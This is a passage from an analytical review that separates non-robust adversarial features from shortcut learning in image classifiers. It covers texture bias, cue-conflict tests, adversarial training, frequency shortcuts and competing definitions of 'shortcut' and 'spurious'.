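| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The shape-bias formula does not measure how often a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When ImageNet networks could choose any of the 1,000 classes, they averaged 4% accuracy on shape and 21% on texture, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. When they could choose only among the test's own classes, they averaged 20% and 30%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

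The images also contain more texture than shape, because the texture fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background changed from white to the full texture. The networks' preference therefore partly results from how Geirhos and colleagues made the images.

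### Strong patterns and faint ones

There is better evidence that texture predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that can only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches. Such a network had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Patches this small contain mostly texture and colour, though some include a piece of an outline.

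Whether a small change can reverse a texture depends on the texture's contrast. Suppose a pattern on cows raises half of an image's 10,000 pixel values by *a* and lowers the other half by *a*, while camels have the same pattern with light and dark swapped. A network could measure the pattern by adding the values that are raised on cows, subtracting those that are lowered on cows, and dividing by 10,000. The result is *a* for cows and −*a* for camels.

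An attacker who can change each number by up to 8/255 can lower the cow's score by about 0.03. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 3 can do the same by changing every number by 3/√10,000, or 0.03. The score stays positive, at about 0.17, if the texture is clearly visible (a = 0.2), but falls to about −0.02, which indicates "camel", if the texture is barely visible (a = 0.01).

The result doesn't depend on how fine the pattern is. Blur, by contrast, erases fine patterns whether they are strong or faint and leaves broad ones mostly intact. In photographs, fine detail is often faint, so fineness and faintness are easy to confuse.

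Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet image the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images had the right class among its five best guesses for only 16.4% of the stylized ones. After training on stylized images, it reached 79.0%, so they still contained enough information to recognise the objects. The network limited to small patches reached only 10.0% even after the same training. A classifier can therefore still work under this shift if it relies on larger structures, but not if it relies on local texture.

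Stylization is designed to remove the link between texture and class. In most new photographs, elephants still have elephant skin, so we can't assume that the link breaks under a natural shift.

| | Predicts the label on i.i.d. tests | A small change can reverse it | Stops predicting after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible texture | Yes | Not the texture itself, but possibly a network's measure of it | Yes under stylization; unclear for new photographs |
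| Imperceptible fine detail | Yes | Yes, if it is weaker than the attacker's limit | Often under blur or noise; less clearly on CIFAR-10.1 |

The entries for fine detail rest on the experiments with relabelled, blurred and noisy images described earlier.

### Do adversarially trained networks prefer shape?

Adversarial training should weaken a network's use of any texture that small changes can reverse. Zhang and Zhu tested this in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), using ResNet-18s on two photograph collections, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. They also stopped one network's standard training early to check whether lower accuracy on ordinary images could explain the results. The stylized columns count only images the network classified correctly before stylization.

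| Training | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, stylized | Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | Tiny ImageNet, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, stopped early | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |

The adversarially trained network did better on stylized images in both collections, but by only three points on Caltech-256. Zhang and Zhu also cut images into squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys the shape but keeps much of the texture. On these images, adversarially trained networks usually did worse than standard ones.

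The change is larger on cue-conflict images. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, using an ℓ2 limit of 3. The average shape bias rose from about 25% in the standard models to 67% in the adversarially trained ones. For ResNet-50, it rose from 22% to 70%.

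The adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the shape more often than the standard one, so its higher ratio isn't just the result of getting worse at recognising texture. Each network matched either the shape or the texture in between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 images. Applied to those totals, the percentages imply that the standard ResNet-50 matched the shape at most about 195 times and the adversarially trained one at least about 470 times.

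These results fit the idea that standard networks detect texture partly through non-robust features. But the adversarially trained networks still followed the texture in about a third of these answers, so some of the texture features they use are probably robust to small changes. Adversarial training with ℓ2 limits also tends to increase reliance on backgrounds, so a network that favors shape over texture may still use more than the object itself.

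### Is it shape that helps with corrupted images?

Geirhos and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on stylized images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81% and improved its accuracy on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones. They attributed the gain in accuracy to the stronger preference for shape. But stylization also exposes a network to more varied images, which could improve accuracy by itself.

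Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by training ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes with different kinds of extra images, including edge maps, which are line drawings that keep an object's contours but not its texture. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on them. The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their average accuracy on 15 types of corruption.

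| Extra training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

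Edge maps greatly increased the preference for shape but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy on corrupted images, with a much smaller increase in the preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles cause the improvement and that the preference for shape is mostly a by-product.

The networks are compared mainly by their number of shape answers, which makes training on edge maps look more effective than training on stylized photographs. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers reverses that order, because the network trained on stylized photographs almost never followed the texture. The data therefore leave open whether ignoring texture helps, but they show that using shape more often isn't enough.

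Chen and colleagues' results for adversarially trained networks support this. On corrupted versions of images that both the standard and adversarially trained networks had classified correctly, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 56.9% to 48.8% and GoogLeNet's from 58.3% to 38.8%, even though it had led both to classify more by shape than by texture. Only AlexNet improved, from 35.1% to 44.9%.

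### The 2025 challenge to texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the original conclusion. They object that the copied textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, and that texture fills the background. They also object that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

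They also argue that a test with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, not how much it needs each one in an ordinary image. So they weakened one cue at a time and measured what share of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut images into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written class names instead of icons.

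| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, even though each square kept its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

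The comparison depends on how much of each cue the changes removed. Burgert and colleagues measured this and found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between squares, and they acknowledge that these edges may affect the networks.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fairer. They used a fixed set of hand-designed measurements to calculate J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. They defined the damage from a change as the fraction of J it removes, 1 − J(changed)/J(original). At equal damage, they compared the effect of blurring images, which weakens texture, with the effect of bending them, which distorts shape. All five convolutional networks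 kept less accuracy on the blurred images than on the bent ones, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

The result also depends on the chosen changes. At a typical setting, the blur reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value, so part of the loss may come from weaker outlines.

Another reply, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), argues that the 2025 test doesn't fully remove either texture or shape, and that convolution causes texture bias. Kayyam trained small networks on textured squares and circles, where either cue was enough to identify the class. When he swapped the textures, the networks mostly classified the images by texture. But two kinds of network without standard convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, which weakens the case for blaming convolution.

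Resolving this dispute wouldn't establish whether texture is a non-robust feature, a shortcut or neither. The tests measure which cue networks use, but not whether an attacker can reverse the texture cue with a small change or whether texture still predicts the label in new photographs. The intended rule also varies with the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for aerial and satellite images rely on texture more than those for ordinary photographs. Texture can be a core feature of a field or a residential area, so the designer may have intended the network to rely on it.

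### Shortcuts in frequency bands

Some researchers describe shortcuts by frequency instead of texture. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) uses the term "frequency shortcuts" for cases where a network recognises a class from only a few frequency bands. In one experiment, the researchers created artificial datasets in which one class contained patterns from every band, then removed some bands from the test images. If the network still recognised the class, they concluded that it probably relied on the remaining bands.

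This shows that a few bands can be enough to predict the label, which makes them useful features. But accuracy stayed high when the test images changed, so the result doesn't establish that the bands are shortcuts as defined here. To count as shortcuts, they would have to make the network fail under a shift that leaves the intended rule intact, such as a blur that removes those bands but leaves the object recognisable.

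Nor does using few bands make a feature non-robust, because a strong pattern in one high-frequency band can survive an attack.

### What a paper would have to measure

A cue-conflict score is not enough to classify texture as a non-robust feature or a shortcut. Anilkumar Girija's method, for example, lowers ResNet-50's texture bias from 55% to 30%, but this doesn't establish that the texture was a shortcut. That would require evidence that a texture-based rule fails under a specified distribution shift while the intended rule still works. Photographs of hairless cats would be a natural test for a network that recognises cats by their fur.

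To show that texture is non-robust, researchers would have to define a measure of texture, confirm that it predicts the label on ordinary images, and attack that measure within a stated perturbation set. Low adversarial accuracy for the whole network isn't enough, because the attack may have changed something other than the texture measure.

The answer also depends on the attacker's limit and the shift, as it did for the backgrounds of the cow and camel photographs. An attacker who may change each of the 10,000 numbers by 0.25 can reverse even the strong texture, which makes it non-robust. The texture is still not a shortcut if the new photographs show the animals with their usual coats.

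## Are non-robust features a kind of shortcut, and where are the two confused?

Whether non-robust features are a kind of shortcut depends on the definition of a shortcut. Most known non-robust features qualify if a shortcut is any rule that people did not intend, but only some do if it is a rule that fails when the data come from somewhere else. In the cow and camel example, a small change can reverse both the fine pattern and the scanner mark, but only the scanner mark stops being predictive at the zoos. Researchers and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably, which is mostly harmless but sometimes leads to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

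### The case for a single category

In the 2019 published discussion of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, two commentators argued for treating non-robust features and shortcuts as one category. Researchers on distribution shift already accepted that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial patterns that happen to predict the label, and the commentators saw the paper's hypothesis as a special case of this idea. On this view, an attack is the worst distribution shift that an adversary can find. The commentators cited ImageNet models that classify from high frequencies alone, and the accuracy that adversarially trained models lose on foggy images, as signs that adversarial training swaps one set of superficial patterns for another.

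Geirhos and colleagues made the argument more cautiously a year later. They wrote that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a result of shortcut learning, because attacks change patterns that predict the label well. They also listed attacks among useful out-of-distribution tests, describing them as "model-specific worst-case o.o.d. data".

Adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk on the worst distribution within the attacker's limit, so we can count an attack as a distribution shift. A useful non-robust feature points to the wrong class under attack, so any rule based on it fails under that shift. If the intended rule still works under attack, every such rule is a shortcut by definition. But that doesn't settle whether the rule fails on new photographs, which is usually what people want to know when they ask about shortcuts.

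Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, agreed that the usual perturbation sets are "a very small subset" of the changes that models should withstand. They neither accepted nor rejected the claim that their hypothesis was a special case. They wrote that their work was about how far models and people rely on the same patterns, and that finding other kinds of useful but incomprehensible patterns would further support their thesis.

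Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, trace distribution shift, adversarial examples and bias towards majority groups to shortcut learning, and argue for a single solution to all three. They propose a method for detecting shortcut learning that records how each neuron in a network responds to many inputs and treats two neurons as close if their responses are highly correlated. The method then links neurons at increasing distances and looks for loops that persist over a wide range of distances.

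They trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 and 70 on each of six versions altered with "unlearnable" perturbations, which data owners add so that models trained on the images do badly on ordinary ones. The loops' average persistence differed clearly between the original and each altered version. These perturbations resemble the scanner mark because they are faint and don't help classify unaltered images. A second case study used photographs of faces, with gender as the shortcut, which is closer to the background. Neither case involves a feature like the fine pattern, which a small change can reverse but which keeps predicting the label elsewhere. The results therefore suggest that one method may detect several kinds of shortcut, but not that it would also detect reliance on features like that.

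### Does training produce both for the same reason?

Standard training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label. This explains why a model learns to associate grass with cows. The experiment with relabelled images suggests that it also explains much of a model's reliance on patterns that a small change to the image can reverse.

Engstrom and colleagues contrast two ways an adversarial attack could work. In "World 1", the attacker exploits a large weight that the model gives to something that doesn't help with new images. A second model trained on the resulting adversarial examples would learn something useless. In "World 2", the attacker changes features that do help. The second models in their experiment classified ordinary images far better than chance, so at least some attacks belong to World 2.

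Other attacks belong to World 1. In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other models, and new classifiers could not learn useful features from them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result and took it as further evidence that attacks transfer between models when they change useful features. Adversarial examples like Nakkiran's can't come from a shortcut, because a shortcut has to work on i.i.d. test data.

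Even where non-robust features and shortcuts share a cause, this is weak evidence that they form a single category, because core features share that cause too. Training rewards the shape of a cow for the same reason that it rewards grass and fine patterns.

Whether a network relies on a feature also depends on how easily it learns the feature, not only on how well the feature predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics and note that the usual training loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports an experiment with coloured digits in which a network learned the colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. How easily a network learns a feature is a different property from how large a change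 is needed to reverse the feature.

### Do both depart from what people intend?

Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that his group's work showed "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models". Geirhos and colleagues likewise describe shortcuts as a mismatch between the intended solution and the learned one. But identifying a non-robust feature requires someone to decide which changes to an image shouldn't matter, whereas identifying a shortcut requires them to decide which rule the model should follow.

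A model can follow an unintended rule without being sensitive to small changes. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the researchers controlled for smell. Nothing in the story suggests that the smell was faint, so a small change in it might not have misled them.

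Conversely, people sometimes want a model to use a feature that they can't see. Suppose a hospital wants a network to find tumours that doctors miss. If tumours cause a faint pattern in the tissue, the hospital intends the network to use that pattern, even though an attacker could reverse it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that in medicine we may want a model to do better than people, and so to use a different rule.

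### Real patterns or artefacts?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether science should rely on useful features that people can't understand. The problem resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t supports "emeralds are grue" as much as "emeralds are green". Likewise, the shape and location rules for the star and moon pictures agree on all the training data and differ only later. Willard Van Orman Quine answered that evolution has given people a preference for features that tend to be reliable. Attacks exploit features that people don't respond to, so we can't use that preference to decide whether to trust those features.

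Critics had treated non-robust features as noise, and defenders as real structure in the data. Buckner adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that an instrument creates when it interacts with the world. A lens flare helps to predict where the light source is, but its appearance depends partly on the lens. Buckner's other example comes from signal processing. If we approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but misstates the signal's value there.

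Some patterns that people can't see are real. Many animals, including birds, have four types of colour receptor instead of the usual human three, so plumage that looks dull to people may have vivid contrasts for birds.

An artefact may or may not be a shortcut. Lens flares predict the sun's position as long as photographers use similar lenses, but a rule based on them could fail with a different lens. If the network creates the artefact, the rule could fail when a different kind of network is trained.

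Buckner proposes testing for artefacts by "triangulation", checking whether the same feature appears across very different methods. The evidence is mixed. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* found that five network architectures could learn from relabelled adversarial images, so the features they learned are less likely to be artefacts of a single architecture. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that non-robust features are largely useless in self-supervised learning, so they could still be artefacts of training with labels.

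Another test is to change the feature and see whether anything else changes. Buckner used to cycle through a forest where flickering sunlight reliably triggered a migraine aura, a disturbance of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it with medicine would not have changed the forest. This test is harder to apply to photographs, because editing a photograph of a cow doesn't change the cow itself, whether the edit is to a fine pattern or to the cow's shape.

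Buckner also recommends sorting non-robust features into types before deciding which to keep. One type, described by Gabriel Goh, mixes useful and useless features. There is little reason to keep it, because the useful part alone would predict the same thing. Another type combines many weak features into a useful one, and Buckner suggests that scientists might want to keep some of these.

### Does removing one remove the other?

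Most of the evidence suggests that non-robust features and shortcuts are separate problems, because a remedy for one doesn't reliably help with the other. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training with ℓ2 limits tends to increase reliance on backgrounds. CLIP does well on several natural shifts, but an attacker can fool it with changes smaller than one brightness level.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning* reports that, in the experiment with coloured digits, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the images increased reliance on colour. A likely reason is that the colour is the same all over the digit, so a network can average out the noise, whereas the digit's shape depends on where each stroke lies. Smaller training batches reduced reliance on colour, although they are not a defence against attacks.

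Adversarial training did, however, make Tao and colleagues' networks rely less on shortcuts that the attacker could reverse or erase. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* also found that max-norm perturbations slightly reduced reliance on some spurious features. Whether a remedy for one problem helps with the other therefore depends on the features and the attack.

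### Competing definitions of "shortcut" and "spurious"

For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Samuel Bell and Skyler Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition of "spurious". Instead, researchers had four main reasons for objecting to a correlation:

- It isn't relevant to the task.
- It doesn't hold in unseen data.
- A person doing the same task wouldn't use it.
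- Using it would be socially or ethically harmful.

All four objections apply to the metal token in the pneumonia scans, so that example can't show which one a researcher has in mind. The fine pattern can help distinguish them because it still predicts the label in the zoo photographs, but a person wouldn't use it.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* lists three existing definitions of a shortcut: a feature that works on i.i.d. data but fails under a distribution shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and any feature that is "adversarially brittle and non-robust". The paper credits the third to Ilyas and colleagues. But their formal definition is of non-robust features, and a feature can meet it and still predict the label in new data.

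The paper then proposes its own definition, which compares two features using pairs of images. For each pair, it scores 1 if the model gives both images the same answer and 0 if not, then subtracts 1 if the true labels are the same. Suppose a classifier relies on a single feature, such as the fine pattern, and we compare it with a core feature that always matches the animal.

- If two photographs show the same animal but differ in the fine pattern, the classifier gives different answers, and the score is 0 − 1 = −1.
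- If they show different animals but share the pattern, the classifier gives the same answer, and the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

The "shortcut bias" is half the difference between the two averages, which is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the highest possible value. A classifier that relied on shape would also have a shortcut bias of 1, because shape is wrong in 10% of photographs. The paper proves that if a perfect core feature exists, any classifier with accuracy above 0% but below 100% has some shortcut relative to it. By this definition, a shortcut doesn't have to fail under a distribution shift.

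The table applies these definitions to the four invented features.

| Reason for calling it a shortcut or spurious | Shape | Background | Fine pattern | Scanner mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops working at the zoos | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A change of 0.2 can reverse it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The animal doesn't cause it | No | Yes | Depends on its source | Yes |
| People wouldn't rely on it | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
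| A classifier follows it and it is sometimes wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry "mostly" reflects a finding that Geirhos and colleagues cite. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they depend on those surroundings much less than networks do.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* illustrates spurious correlation with an attribute that occurs in more than one class. Shape also fits that description, since some cows look like camels. The paper's definition therefore excludes shape only by requiring the attribute to be "non-predictive".

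### Loose wording that does little harm

One example in Engstrom and colleagues' reply could be mistaken for a confusion of non-robust features with shortcuts. Eric Wallace had trained new models on images that carried an earlier model's wrong labels, and the new models still learned to classify ordinary images. He argued that relabelled adversarial images also pass information from one model to another through their labels. In response, Engstrom and colleagues imagined a model that associates "green background" with "frog", so it labels a horse on a green background as a frog. A new model trained on that label would also associate green with frogs, and would classify some real frogs correctly.

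This example only explains how a new model can learn a useful feature from a wrong label. Out of context, readers could take it to mean that a green background is a non-robust feature, but it does not imply that a small change could reverse the background.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* uses "non-robust" in two senses, but this doesn't affect its results, because it defines accuracy after a shift separately and calculates it directly. Likewise, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* credits a definition to Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't use it in its own definition or theorems.

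In their artificial example, Chen and colleagues call the feature that is harder to attack "non-robust". They write that the decoy prompt absorbs "the non-robust features", meaning those that fail on new classes. Their other term, "pseudo-robust", is clearer.

They also use "shortcut" for two different mechanisms. They suggest that real models learn to recognise the particular patterns that the attack algorithm produces. In the artificial example, the shortcut is a strong feature whose relation to the label reverses in the new classes. If their account of real models is right, a different attack algorithm might defeat those models even on the training classes, but the artificial example gives no reason to expect that.

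### Confusions that change a conclusion

In 2019, the website Boing Boing explained Ilyas and colleagues' paper using the example of a classifier that tells men from women. If every woman in the training photographs has a light background, the classifier may label anyone in front of a light background as a woman. The article also defines "non-robust" as "spurious".

Telling men from women by whether the background is light or dark is a good example of a shortcut but a poor one of a non-robust feature, because a small change to the image can't turn a light background into a dark one. The example also suggests the wrong remedy for non-robust features. Photographing men and women against the same backgrounds would remove the shortcut, but the classifier could still rely on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse.

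The article also wrongly reports that models work equally well whether they are trained on images with or without non-robust features. As Buckner notes, models trained on images without these features were less accurate on ordinary images. Readers of the article would therefore not learn that removing the features lowers accuracy, which is part of the evidence that they are useful.

Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, studied classifiers that recognise drones among other objects, such as birds and airliners. They interpret Ilyas and colleagues as claiming that models learn "spurious" correlations with texture and background, and that attacks change the texture and background but not the object. They repeated the random-target experiment with three small networks and concluded that non-robust features are sometimes useless.

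Lau and colleagues used much larger attacks than Ilyas and colleagues did. An ℓ2 limit of 0.25 was not effective against the drone classifiers, so they concentrated on max-norm limits of 0.25 and 0.5. If image values range from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.25 lets an attacker change each value by about 64 brightness levels out of 255. That is enough to reverse a clearly visible texture, so the result provides little evidence about the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. When Lau and colleagues lowered the limit to 4/255, new models learned something from the perturbations of all three networks.

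Lau and colleagues draw several of their conclusions from test images that they perturbed and relabelled in the same way as the training images. Two of the three networks scored almost perfectly on these images at the larger limits, which shows that the attack added a consistent signal, but not that the signal predicts whether an ordinary photograph contains a drone. On unaltered test images, all the models trained with a limit of 0.5 did no better than chance. The experiments also didn't vary texture or background separately, so they can't show that either one made the classifiers vulnerable.

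Buckner writes that in machine learning "non-robust" means "incomprehensible to humans". But a feature can be incomprehensible and still survive every small change to the input, as a strong but complicated pattern would. This distinction affects Buckner's speculation that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, may depend on features like those that make image classifiers vulnerable. The features Buckner has in mind are complex, useful and spread across the whole protein, but none of these properties implies that a small change could reverse them. AlphaFold's success therefore isn't evidence that non-robust features are scientifically useful.

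### What "robust" and "natural" leave out

"Robust" can refer to accuracy under attack, accuracy on corrupted images, accuracy on new photographs, or effective robustness. A result for one of these is not evidence for another. In the cow and camel example, the classifier that relies on the background has high adversarial accuracy, so someone could fairly call it robust. But using it at the zoos instead of the standard classifier would lower accuracy by 22.5 points.

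The opposite mistake is to infer from low adversarial accuracy that a model's features will fail on new data. The label "Spurious" in *Natural Jammers* makes this mistake more likely. A developer who removed the features behind those images might remove a fine pattern that still works at the zoos.

"Natural adversarial examples" is ambiguous in a different way. Researchers use the term for unaltered photographs that models get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues describe one such dataset, ImageNet-A, as natural images that several leading models consistently misclassify. Because these photographs are unaltered, a low score on them doesn't show that a model relies on features that a small change can reverse.

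Such photographs can also come from the training distribution. In the cow and camel example, the standard classifier misclassifies about 0.7% of the photographs from that distribution. Suppose someone collects only the misclassified ones into a test set.

| Classifier | Selected photographs | Zoo photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 72.5% |
| Follows the background | 33% | 50% |
| Follows shape | 90% | 90% |

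The background classifier looks better than the standard one on the selected photographs only because whoever built the test set chose photographs that the standard classifier got wrong. The standard classifier is clearly better at the zoos.

### What a claim should specify

A claim that a model relies on non-robust features or shortcuts should specify:

- **The feature.** How do the researchers measure it, or is the claim only about the model as a whole?
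- **The attacker.** Which changes may the attacker make, in which norm and up to what limit?
- **The shift.** Where do the new data come from, and how do they differ from the training data?
- **The intended rule.** What should the model use instead, and does that still work after the shift?
- **The comparison.** Which accuracy did the researchers measure, and how does it compare with that of a standard model that is equally accurate on ordinary images?
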